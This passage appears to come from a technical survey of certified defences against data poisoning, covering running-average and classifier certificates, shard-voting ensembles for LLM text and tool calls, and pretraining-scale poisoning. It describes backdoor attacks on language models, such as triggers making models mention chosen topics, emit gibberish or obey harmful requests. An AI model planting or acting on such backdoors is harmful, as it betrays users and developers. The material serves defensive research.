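A badly chosen $\lambda$ gives a valid but useless answer. For instance, if $\lambda$ is zero everywhere, $C$ is the highest loss that any weights could have. Bose and colleagues derive the theorem from linear programming duality, which also implies that the best possible $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case under certain conditions.

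### The running average again

Bose and colleagues use a quadratic $\lambda$, which makes the maximum practical to compute. They first apply their method to the running average from earlier, $\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\theta_t+\eta z_t$.

Suppose the learner is estimating a single number with $\eta=0.1$. Honest points have a variance of 1, and 5% of all points come from an attacker, who can place them up to 10 away from the true average. Let $e$ be the learner's current error and $e^2$ the loss. The attacker does most harm by pushing the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong. After one such step, the expected squared error is

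$$0.81e^2+0.09|e|+0.0595.$$

With $\lambda=Ae^2$, the limit is therefore

$$C=\max_e\Big\{e^2+A\big(0.0595+0.09|e|-0.19e^2\big)\Big\}.$$

Setting $A=20$ gives 1.48, $A=10$ gives 0.82, and the best choice, $A \approx 7.3$, gives 0.71. When $A$ is below about 5.3 there is no limit, because the $e^2$ outside the brackets outweighs the one inside.

Without an attack, the average squared error would be about 0.05. An attacker who doesn't look at the model and puts all his points 10 above the true average raises the error to 0.55. One who looks first and pushes the estimate further towards whichever side of the true average it is on raises the error slightly more, but no attacker can raise it above 0.71. Unlike the intervals around a network's weights, this limit doesn't widen with each update, because the calculation accounts for how honest points pull the estimate back.

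Bose and colleagues propose adding random noise to each update as a defence, and tuning the amount and shape of the noise against the certificate. They report that this significantly reduced the error when they estimated averages of 20 numbers at once. The improvement may be real, but their theorem doesn't explain it, because noise only adds a term that is never negative. In the example above, noise with a variance of 1 would raise the best limit from 0.71 to 0.79.

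### Classifiers and ratings

Regularisation is easier to justify as a defence. The second application is a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, with $z$ now standing for a data point's features multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$, and scaled to a length of at most 1. The update is

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\sigma\eta)\,\theta+\eta z\quad\text{if }\langle\theta,z\rangle\le1,$$

and otherwise the weights only shrink by the factor $1-\sigma\eta$. A point that the model already fits well therefore has no effect beyond this shrinkage. Poison chosen in advance may stop working for this reason, but an attacker who sees the weights can always find a point that the model doesn't fit.

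The shrinkage keeps the weight vector's length at or below $1/\sigma$, so the search for the worst weights covers a limited region. The developer also has to know whether each honest point would still affect the model, which depends on the weights. Bose and colleagues let each of these yes-or-no answers take any value between zero and one, which makes the problem solvable but the limit looser.

Stronger regularisation restrains the attacker but also stops the model from learning as much. To balance the two, the developer chooses $\eta$ and $\sigma$ to minimise

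$$\text{loss without an attack}+\kappa\times\text{certified limit},$$

averaged over several datasets, where $\kappa$ sets the importance of robustness. The calculation needs honest data, which the developer doesn't have before the stream begins, so he uses similar tasks. To prepare a model for telling ones from sevens, Bose and colleagues tuned it on four other pairs of digits, such as fours and nines.

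The experiments tested the method on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of points poisoned. The image features came from a pretrained network and were reduced to the 30 directions with the most variation. Two of the attacks used the current weights to search for a harmful point, and a third flipped the label of an existing point. The loss under the strongest attack was always below the certified limit.

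Another test used HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers use such scores to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is and guides the chatbot's training. The reward model in this test was a linear function of features from BERT, a pretrained language model. Badly chosen settings raised both the certified limit and the damage from actual attacks, so the certificate was useful for finding safer settings.

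The attacker's budget in these certificates is a rate, so it never runs out. The developer also doesn't have to store old data. But the guarantee covers only the average loss over the long run. A limit of 0.1 would allow a loss of 5 in one week out of every 50. The guarantee also covers only a linear model on fixed features, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. They suggest that AI systems might help find a suitable $\lambda$, since such systems have already found similar functions that prove physical systems are stable.

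### When the error can shrink to zero

In the running-average example, the damage never goes away while poison keeps arriving. Hu and Duan study when a model can still converge to the right answer, using a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees the model and the current batch, and chooses poison to raise the error. The defender tries to lower it by choosing how strongly to penalize moving away from the old weights in each direction.

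The outcome depends on how many of the $T$ batches the attacker poisons, how large the poison is, and whether it pushes in a consistent direction or averages out to zero:

| Poisoned batches | Size of the poison | Consistent direction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all batches | Limited | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| A fixed share of all batches | Grows with $T$ | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
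| A fixed number | Grows with $T$ | Yes or no | Converges if the defender detects and rejects suspicious updates |
| A fixed share of all batches | Limited | No | Converges, and faster with a tuned penalty |

The proof of the first result needs only a model with one weight. Suppose the right answer is $w^*$, each honest batch gives a noisy estimate $y_t$ of it, and the attacker adds $\Delta$ to every batch. The update is

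$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\Delta),$$

where the penalty determines $c_t$, a number between zero and one. If the model learns enough from new data to forget its starting point, it settles around $w^*+\Delta$. If it doesn't, the error in its starting point never disappears.

If the attacker poisoned one batch in 20 at random, instead of every batch, the same model would still be off by $\Delta/20$ on average. The theorem covers only learners that use this kind of penalty. A learner that kept separate estimates from many batches and took their median could limit the damage however large $\Delta$ was, provided most batches were clean.

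Poison that averages out to zero can also prevent convergence if it is large enough. Averaging $T$ batches divides the variance of their noise by $T$. If the attacker can add noise whose variance grows in proportion to $T$, the average never gets more accurate.

### Catching rare attacks, and resisting frequent ones

When only a few batches are poisoned, the defender can try to reject them. A large jump in the weights isn't enough to identify the culprit. If a poisoned batch moves a weight from 5 to 9, the next honest batch will pull it back, and that correction may look just as suspicious. This is why Hu and Duan's defence compares the last two updates. For a model with one weight and a constant $c$,

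$$(w_t-w_{t-1})-c\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})=(1-c)(y_t-y_{t-1}),$$

where the $y$ values now include any poison. Only the disagreement between the last two batches is left. An attacker could keep this difference small by increasing the poison gradually, but with only a few poisoned batches he couldn't take it very far.

The bound on this defence's error is proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned batches, and inversely proportional to the allowed chance of a false alarm at any point in the run. Allowing a 5% chance therefore multiplies the bound by 20.

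The experiments did not follow the theorem closely. The theorem covers only altered labels, but in the test on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, the attacker used a crude attack that added 10 to every feature of the images in a poisoned batch. The defence flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five, instead of using the threshold from the proof. It also caught every attack on a small network trained from scratch, which suggests that the idea can work on nonlinear models, though the guarantee doesn't cover them.

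Memory is another obstacle, because the exact method stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. The classifier for CIFAR-100 has 76,800 weights in its only trainable layer, so the method would store nearly 18 billion numbers. An approximation that keeps only the diagonal of each matrix reduces the storage to a small multiple of $p$.

Rejecting suspicious batches doesn't help if the attacker poisons nearly all of them, because the model would stop learning. Hu and Duan instead tune the penalty, assuming the poison is limited and averages out to zero. The attacker does most damage by concentrating his noise on directions in which the data gives little information about the right weights. Their penalty makes the model equally sensitive in several of these directions, so he gains nothing by concentrating on one. They prove a better bound for this penalty than for the standard one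 in a special case where the set of vulnerable directions stays the same.

On CIFAR-100 with every batch open to attack, this defence kept accuracy higher than elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that protects the weights most important for earlier batches. A method that stores old examples and retrains on them was the least accurate. It had been more accurate than elastic weight consolidation when attacks were rare, because its clean examples kept the model from drifting too far.

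However, the guarantee for frequent attacks has limited practical use, because an attacker who can poison many batches has no obvious reason to make the poison average out to zero when he could push every batch in the same direction.

### Votes under an adaptive attacker

Vote-based certificates predate most of this work, and their proofs assume a finished dataset. But for a deterministic vote over shards, the existing proof also covers an attacker who adapts. Suppose he has inserted eight samples over ten updates, choosing each one after studying the model. The resulting dataset differs from the clean one by eight insertions, and a certificate with a radius of nine covers every such dataset, however he chose the samples. Adapting doesn't increase the number of samples he can insert.

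Adaptation is more of a problem for votes over random subsamples, or bags. The ideal vote, over every possible bag, is safe for the same reason as the vote over shards, but the developer's estimate of it is reliable only if the attacker doesn't know which samples were drawn for each bag. With 60,000 samples and 1,000 bags of 30, a sample appears in an average of 0.5 bags, but about 100 samples appear in four or more. An attacker who knew the draws and replaced those 100 could poison about a third of the models, compared with about 5% if he chose 100 samples without knowing the draws.

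If the developer reuses bags from one update to the next, the attacker may not need to see the draws. He can submit a sample, watch how far the votes move, delete it and try another, keeping only the samples that turn out to be in many bags. His final dataset might be well within the budget, but the estimate requires the poison to be independent of the draws, and his no longer would be.

The developer can prevent this by drawing all the bags again after collecting each batch of data, but must then retrain every model and loses the savings from correcting old bags. The certificates of Chen and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't rely on an estimate.

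### Poison that changes what honest users submit

The argument for shards assumes that honest users would have submitted the same data without the attack. Suppose five poisoned ratings change a model's answer to a popular question, and 200 honest users rate the new answer before the next update. Without the attack, they would have rated the old one. The dataset now differs from the clean one by up to 405 samples: the five poisoned ratings, the 200 honest ratings that are missing, and the 200 that replaced them. A radius of nine is no longer enough, even though the attacker submitted only five samples.

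These honest ratings may well repair the damage. If users recognise the new answer as wrong, they will vote it down, and the next update should move the model back. But users may approve of a confident false answer on a subject they know little about. They might also publish it on a website, where a crawler could later collect it as honest text. A certificate has to allow for the worst case, so it can't rely on users' ratings to repair the damage.

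Whether the effect dies out depends on how strongly each change feeds back. Suppose every changed sample alters $g$ honest samples at the next update on average, and each of those alters $g$ more. If $g$ is less than one, $k$ poisoned samples eventually change

$$k(1+g+g^2+\cdots)=\frac{k}{1-g}$$

samples in total. With $g=0.5$, the attack doubles in size, and with $g=0.9$ it grows tenfold. If $g$ is one or more, it can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. The certificates for votes put no limit on $g$, which is likely to be highest for popular questions on which the vote is close.

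The certificate that Bose and colleagues designed for adaptive attackers has the same gap. They assume that honest points come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model's weights are. Hu and Duan likewise assume that honest batches don't depend on the model.

Training only on ratings of answers that had a large certified radius when users saw them ensures that the attack didn't change those answers, but poison can still change which answers qualify. If the developer requires a radius of ten, two poisoned samples could lower an answer's radius from ten to eight and so exclude all its honest ratings. They could also raise another answer's radius from eight to ten and let its ratings in. Some answers will be close to the threshold wherever the developer sets it.

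A safer approach is to collect ratings on answers from a frozen model that the developer trusts, and use those ratings to train the model that keeps learning. Poison in the learning model then can't affect the ratings, as long as users don't see its answers before they rate. The deterministic certificate for shards would hold even against an attacker who watched every update. But the ratings would cover only the frozen model's answers, so the developer would learn nothing from them about the learning model's mistakes.

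## Certificates for language models, and the problem of scale

Researchers designed votes over shards for classifiers, which choose one answer from a short list, such as ten digits or two sentiments. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and everything written so far. A developer can still use voting by treating each token as a separate choice from the whole vocabulary. The ensemble adds the winning token to the text, and then all the models vote on the next one.

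Each of these votes has a certified radius, but the radius holds only if the preceding text stays the same. Suppose someone asks about cleaning products and the ensemble starts its answer with "Never mix". The vote for "Never" has a radius of three and the vote for "mix" has a radius of nine. An attacker with five poisoned samples may be able to change "Never" to "You". The models would then vote on what follows "You", and the radius of nine would no longer apply, because the developer calculated it for text that began with "Never".

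A passage is therefore only as safe as its weakest token. If $r_i$ is the radius of the $i$-th token, given the tokens before it, then the first $L$ tokens together have a radius of at least

$$\min(r_1,r_2,\dots,r_L).$$

An attack within this budget can't change the first token, so the second vote follows the same text as before, and so on up to token $L$. If the radii are 9, 7, 8 and 3, the first three tokens are certified against up to seven poisoned samples, but the first four are certified against only three.

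### Keeping the same words, or keeping out harmful ones

Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), a method from February 2026, extends Levine and Feizi's vote to generated text. It can give two kinds of guarantee. Stability means that no attack within the budget can change any token of a response. Validity means that no such attack can make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output, although it may change the response in other ways.

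Stability is often stricter than a developer needs. "Sorry, I can't help" and "I can't help with that" are equally good refusals, but an attack that swaps one for the other breaks stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, and the developer wants to be sure that the reply won't start with "Sure":

| First token | Votes without poison | Votes after the cheapest attack for "Sure" |
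|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 8 | 5 |
| I | 7 | 5 |
| As | 4 | 4 |
| Sure | 1 | 6 |

One poisoned sample can turn a vote for "Sorry" into a vote for "I", which then wins by 8 to 7, so the stability radius is zero. Making "Sure" win takes five changed votes, because the attacker has to bring down both "Sorry" and "I". Four would be enough to overtake "Sorry", but "I" would still be ahead with seven. The validity radius is therefore four.

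TPA finds the cheapest attack by always taking votes from whichever rival is in the lead. Let $v_t$ be the number of votes for the harmful token and $v_c$ the number for each rival $c$. After $r$ changes, the harmful token has at most $v_t+r$ votes, and every rival must have fewer. The attack can succeed only if

$$\sum_{c\ne t}\max\big(0,\;v_c-(v_t+r-1)\big)\le r,$$

because the left side is the number of votes the rivals have to lose. For "Sure", the left side is 7 when $r=4$ and 5 when $r=5$. If the harmful token would win a tie, the developer has to leave out the $-1$.

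Validity covers only the output the developer specified. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" at the start of a reply doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach", or the same phrase after a different opening. Nobody can list every way of giving dangerous advice, so for free text, validity is a guarantee about particular strings rather than meaning.

### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow because no model can start on the next token until all the others have voted. TPA can instead let each model write several tokens before the ensemble votes on the whole phrase. Five-token phrases need a fifth as many rounds of voting. However, longer phrases split the vote. If 20 models all refuse a request, each in different words, every phrase gets one vote and the stability radius is zero.

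In tests with five-token phrases, the validity guarantees were similar to those from voting on each token. Later phrases were harder to change than the opening, because the models tended to settle into a standard refusal. This strengthens the guarantee without making the response more useful.

Conversations may help the defender. If a user replies "Are you sure?" to a poisoned answer, the attack fails unless the ensemble repeats the harmful claim. The attacker can poison the data only once, so poisoning the same set of shards must produce the harmful answer in both votes. TPA uses a collective certificate to search for the set of shards whose poisoning would do the most damage across a group of prompts.

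### Choosing tools with 500 models

Tool calls suit validity certificates because the developer can list every possible output. AI agents call tools to take actions such as searching a database or sending an email, and a poisoned agent might call the wrong tool. TPA's developers took 50,000 examples of tool use, covering the 150 most common tools in a public dataset, and divided them into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, on each shard. The copies share the original weights, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

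The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The median radius was 249 insertions, or 0.5% of the training data. The maximum possible with 500 models is 250, so on at least half of the tests, all or almost all of the models chose the same tool.

The ensemble chose the wrong tool in a third of tests, and some of those choices may also have had large radii.

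Training and deploying all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one GPU. One model takes 0.3 seconds to choose a tool, but running all 500 one after another on the same GPU takes 150 seconds. The developers note that running the models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but that could require hundreds of GPUs for a single tool call.

They also tried training only the last three layers of each copy. The first 13 layers are then identical in every copy, so the ensemble runs them only once. This made the ensemble about six times faster, at roughly 25 seconds per call, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

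### Preference tuning with 20 models

Free text is harder to protect than tool calls. Another test of TPA used a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, divided into 20 shards, to tune three small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A unanimous vote of 20 can withstand nine insertions, or ten if ties go to the original answer. The table gives the range over the three models, and its token counts are averages per response.

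| What the certificate guarantees | Budget of 1 | Budget of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same (ordinary vote) | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% of prompts |
| First token stays the same (run-off vote) | 100% of prompts | 42–62% of prompts |
| Tokens that stay the same (ordinary vote) | 5.8–6.3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Tokens that stay the same (run-off vote) | 8.0–8.3 | 0.8–1.3 |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% of prompts | 26–55% of prompts |
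| Tokens over which a harmful response stays blocked | 20–25 | 8–9 |

Even against one poisoned preference, the stability certificate covers only about the first six to eight tokens of an average response, which is less than a sentence. Against nine poisoned preferences, it covers about one token at most. One person could submit nine preferences in a few minutes, so a developer would need to hash by user for these guarantees to offer much protection.

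The validity figures are better, and they come from a demanding test. The developers fed the ensemble the beginnings of harmful responses from the dataset, then checked whether poison could make it continue with the next harmful token. The models chose tokens with a little randomness in these experiments, and the proofs hold only if the developer fixes the random choices in advance, independently of the data.

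The multi-turn calculation gave far higher validity figures. At a budget of nine, the share of prompts whose first token couldn't become harmful rose to 93–99%, and harmful responses stayed blocked for 21 to 23 tokens.

The multi-turn figures are hard to reconcile with the single-prompt ones. At a budget of seven, the single-prompt calculation left 34% of prompts uncertified for Gemma2-2B. An attacker who controlled nine of its 20 shards, picked at random, would on average win the vote on more than half of those prompts, or at least 17% of all prompts. Yet the multi-turn figure implies that even the best choice of nine shards wins at most 4.5%. The published optimisation problem also lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, while the accompanying proof describes the opposite. This may be only a misprint, but someone should check the multi-turn results before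 a developer relies on them.

### Real attacks on the ensemble

TPA's developers also ran an actual attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data to teach the models to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". The attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in every test. In the test where the single model did worst, the attack raised its rate of mentions by 49 percentage points and the ensemble's by 6. In another test, the increases were 41 and 3 points.

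None of the certificates explain this result, because that much poison reaches every shard. It may have happened partly because each model in the ensemble learned less from the poison. The single model trained for 5,000 steps on all the data, while each of the 20 models in the ensemble trained for 250 steps on its own shard.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They added a black square to some training photographs and changed their labels so that the classifier would associate the square with one class. With 64 poisoned photographs, the attack worked 85% of the time on a single model and 57% of the time on a vote of 16 models, even though a vote of 16 can be certified against at most eight insertions. They also found that an attack can be less effective on a smaller dataset,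 even with the same share of poison, because each model has fewer examples of the trigger to learn from.

With 384 poisoned photographs, the attack worked at least 97% of the time on both. Ensembles can therefore resist attacks well beyond their certified radius, but a somewhat larger attack may eliminate this advantage.

### Triggers that the developer doesn't know

TPA's developers list triggered backdoors among the threats their framework doesn't address. Each certificate applies to one exact prompt, so a certificate for the answer to a question about Tesla doesn't cover the same question with "What do you think?" added at the end. Testing thousands of ordinary prompts before release therefore provides no guarantee about prompts that contain an unknown trigger.

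The developer can get some protection by calculating the radius for each prompt as it arrives, including any trigger it contains. If the radius is at least as large as the attack, the ensemble gives the same answer to that prompt as it would have given after clean training. As Wang and Feizi note, voting protects against backdoors as long as the trigger wouldn't also fool models trained on clean data. But the developer has to run the whole ensemble for every prompt and decide what to do when the radius is too small.

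*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that assumes a limit on the number of words in the trigger instead of the number of poisoned samples. The method is for text classifiers, such as those that tell positive reviews from negative ones. A hash assigns every word in the vocabulary to one of several groups, and each model is trained only on the words in its own group. A trigger word therefore reaches only one model, even if the attacker plants it in thousands of reviews. With seven groups, a unanimous vote withstands a trigger of up to three words. The method also sorts the words within each group so that a trigger can't depend on their order.

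The guarantee covers the trigger but not the damage from wrong labels. If the attacker also relabels the texts, the proof compares the result with that of a classifier trained on the same number of wrong labels without the trigger.

This approach doesn't work for chatbots. A model given a seventh of the words in a film review, in a fixed order, may still correctly classify the review as negative, but it can't learn to write sentences from such data.

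### Trust in the shared model

The tool-calling ensemble could learn from only 100 examples per shard because OLMo had already learned English, and some tool use, from other data. Its certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples. If someone had planted a backdoor in OLMo itself, all 500 copies would inherit it and might all choose the attacker's tool when the trigger appeared. That choice would then have the highest possible certified radius. The proof would still be correct, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would alter the result.

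Fine-tuning has other weak points that such a certificate doesn't cover. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, divide attacks into those made before, during and after fine-tuning. For instance, an attacker might publish a pretrained model with a backdoor or share a malicious adapter. In their experiments, defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

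Adapters that several parties train together have a similar gap. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack that exploits how distributed systems combine LoRA adapters, and leaves certified robustness for that step to future work. Cao and colleagues' method, which takes a vote among models trained by different groups of clients, should still work with adapters, since its proofs don't depend on what the clients train. But it requires keeping a separate adapter for each group, which combining adapters is meant to avoid.

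### What it would take to certify pretraining

Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on about 10 and on about 40 tokens per parameter. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500), with the poisoned documents at random positions in the data.

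Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. After training, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' continuations. They treated a rise of 50 as a sign of noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

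The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. These were simple backdoors, though, and the researchers didn't test whether the ones planted in pretraining would survive later safety training.

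A vote certificate against 250 inserted documents needs at least 501 shards, even if all the models agree, because the attacker could change 250 votes and the remaining 251 must outnumber them. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 shards leaves about 0.5 billion for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the model that all the text could train. If the models split 80 to 20, the developer needs 835 shards, with about 0.3 billion tokens in each.

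The developer could still give every model 13 billion parameters. Training 501 of them on their own shards would take about as much compute as training one on all the text, but each would be trained on far too little text to use its size well. At two bytes per parameter, the ensemble would take up about 13 terabytes, and generating each token would take 501 times as much compute as with a single model. Giving each model 260 billion tokens of its own would require about 130 trillion tokens in total.

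Experiments with images suggest how much this would reduce accuracy. Wang and Feizi trained their ensembles from scratch on 1.28 million small photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time, a vote of three models 35.9%, and a vote of 16 models 18.3%. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using no more shards than the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples one model needs to be accurate. A developer can estimate how many samples a model needs by training one on a small part of the data.

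To save compute, they also divided the width of each model's layers by the square root of the number of models, since a model that learns from less data can be smaller. Training all 16 then took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model. Classifying the test images still took nearly six times as long as with the single model, partly because some of the computation shrinks more slowly than the width.

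If the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, larger datasets make it easier to certify against a fixed number of them. With 15 trillion tokens, each of 501 shards would have about 30 billion, enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But 250 poisoned documents were enough for one attack, and a real attacker could add many more. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, far more than any of these votes could certify against.

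### A limit on this kind of proof

The figure of 501 shards rests on the assumption that a single poisoned document can take over a model, so it doesn't show that certified pretraining is impossible. Suppose a developer could prove that a model trained on one shard always withstands 100 poisoned documents. An attacker with 250 documents could then take over at most two models, because taking over three would require at least 303. Five models would be enough for a vote that was unanimous before the attack to hold by three to two, and each model would have 52 billion tokens to learn from.

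Nobody has such a proof. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, but a better-designed attack, or one with a different goal, might succeed with fewer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can calculate thresholds of this kind, but only for attacks that change labels, and only for much simpler models. The methods that follow each step of training work only on models far smaller than a language model. The conjecture about lethal doses, if true, would set a limit for any defence, but that limit depends on how much clean data a model needs to learn a behaviour. Nobody knows that amount for most of what a chatbot does.

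### From many models back to one

Running hundreds of models for every token is impractical for most products, so developers would like to turn the ensemble into a single model. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) do this by distillation, which means training a student model on the answers of teacher models. They fine-tune one teacher on each data source, such as a company that supplied data. The teachers then jointly write new answers to all the training prompts, and the student, a fresh copy of the original model, learns from those answers.

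In the simplest version, the method scores each possible next token by the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the scores to add up to one. If one teacher gives a token a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.001, its score before rescaling is 0.001. Averaging the two would give about 0.49, and the output would often show a single teacher's unwanted habit.

In one test, both teachers learned to end their answers with a joke, but each learned to start with a different odd prefix. In another, the sources taught a useful classification skill along with unsafe medical advice. The method suppressed the unwanted behaviour and kept the shared skill. The student behaved much like the group of teachers but required running only one model.

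The method has no certificate, and it assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one harmful behaviour. Narang and colleagues also point out that a budget counted in examples doesn't help if one supplier corrupts everything it provides. A developer could give each supplier one vote, as with users, but even a unanimous vote of three suppliers can withstand only one corrupt supplier.

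Distilling a certified ensemble into a student model normally loses the guarantee, because one changed answer in the student's training data could affect any of the student's later answers. The guarantee can carry over if the developer uses a fixed list of trusted prompts and the ensemble's answer to each one has a certified radius at least as large as the attack. The student's training data is then the same with or without the attack. If training is also deterministic, the resulting student is the same too, and it would be certified on every prompt, including ones with triggers.

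This might be possible for some tool calls, but not for chat if the certificates cover only six to eight tokens. The developer also can't drop the prompts whose answers have too small a radius, because poison could then affect which prompts remain.

### Updating the ensemble

For small models, retraining is not the main obstacle. At the speed reported for the tool-calling ensemble, one adapter takes about 14 seconds to train, and even retraining all 500 fits easily into Cursor's five-hour cycle. Cursor's model is probably much larger and learns from far more data per cycle, so retraining an ensemble of such models would take much longer. As with other votes over a fixed number of shards, the limit of 249 insertions would apply to the total over the ensemble's whole history.

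The pretrained model will eventually go out of date. To replace it, the developer has to retrain every adapter and trust the new model's training data too. That data may include web pages an attacker has published since the last version, or text that users copied from the poisoned ensemble.

Distilling the ensemble into one model after each update, and starting the next round from that model, would keep what the ensemble had learned and let the developer discard the old adapters. But unless every answer used for distillation was certified, poison from only a few adapters could spread through the shared starting model to every shard in the next round.
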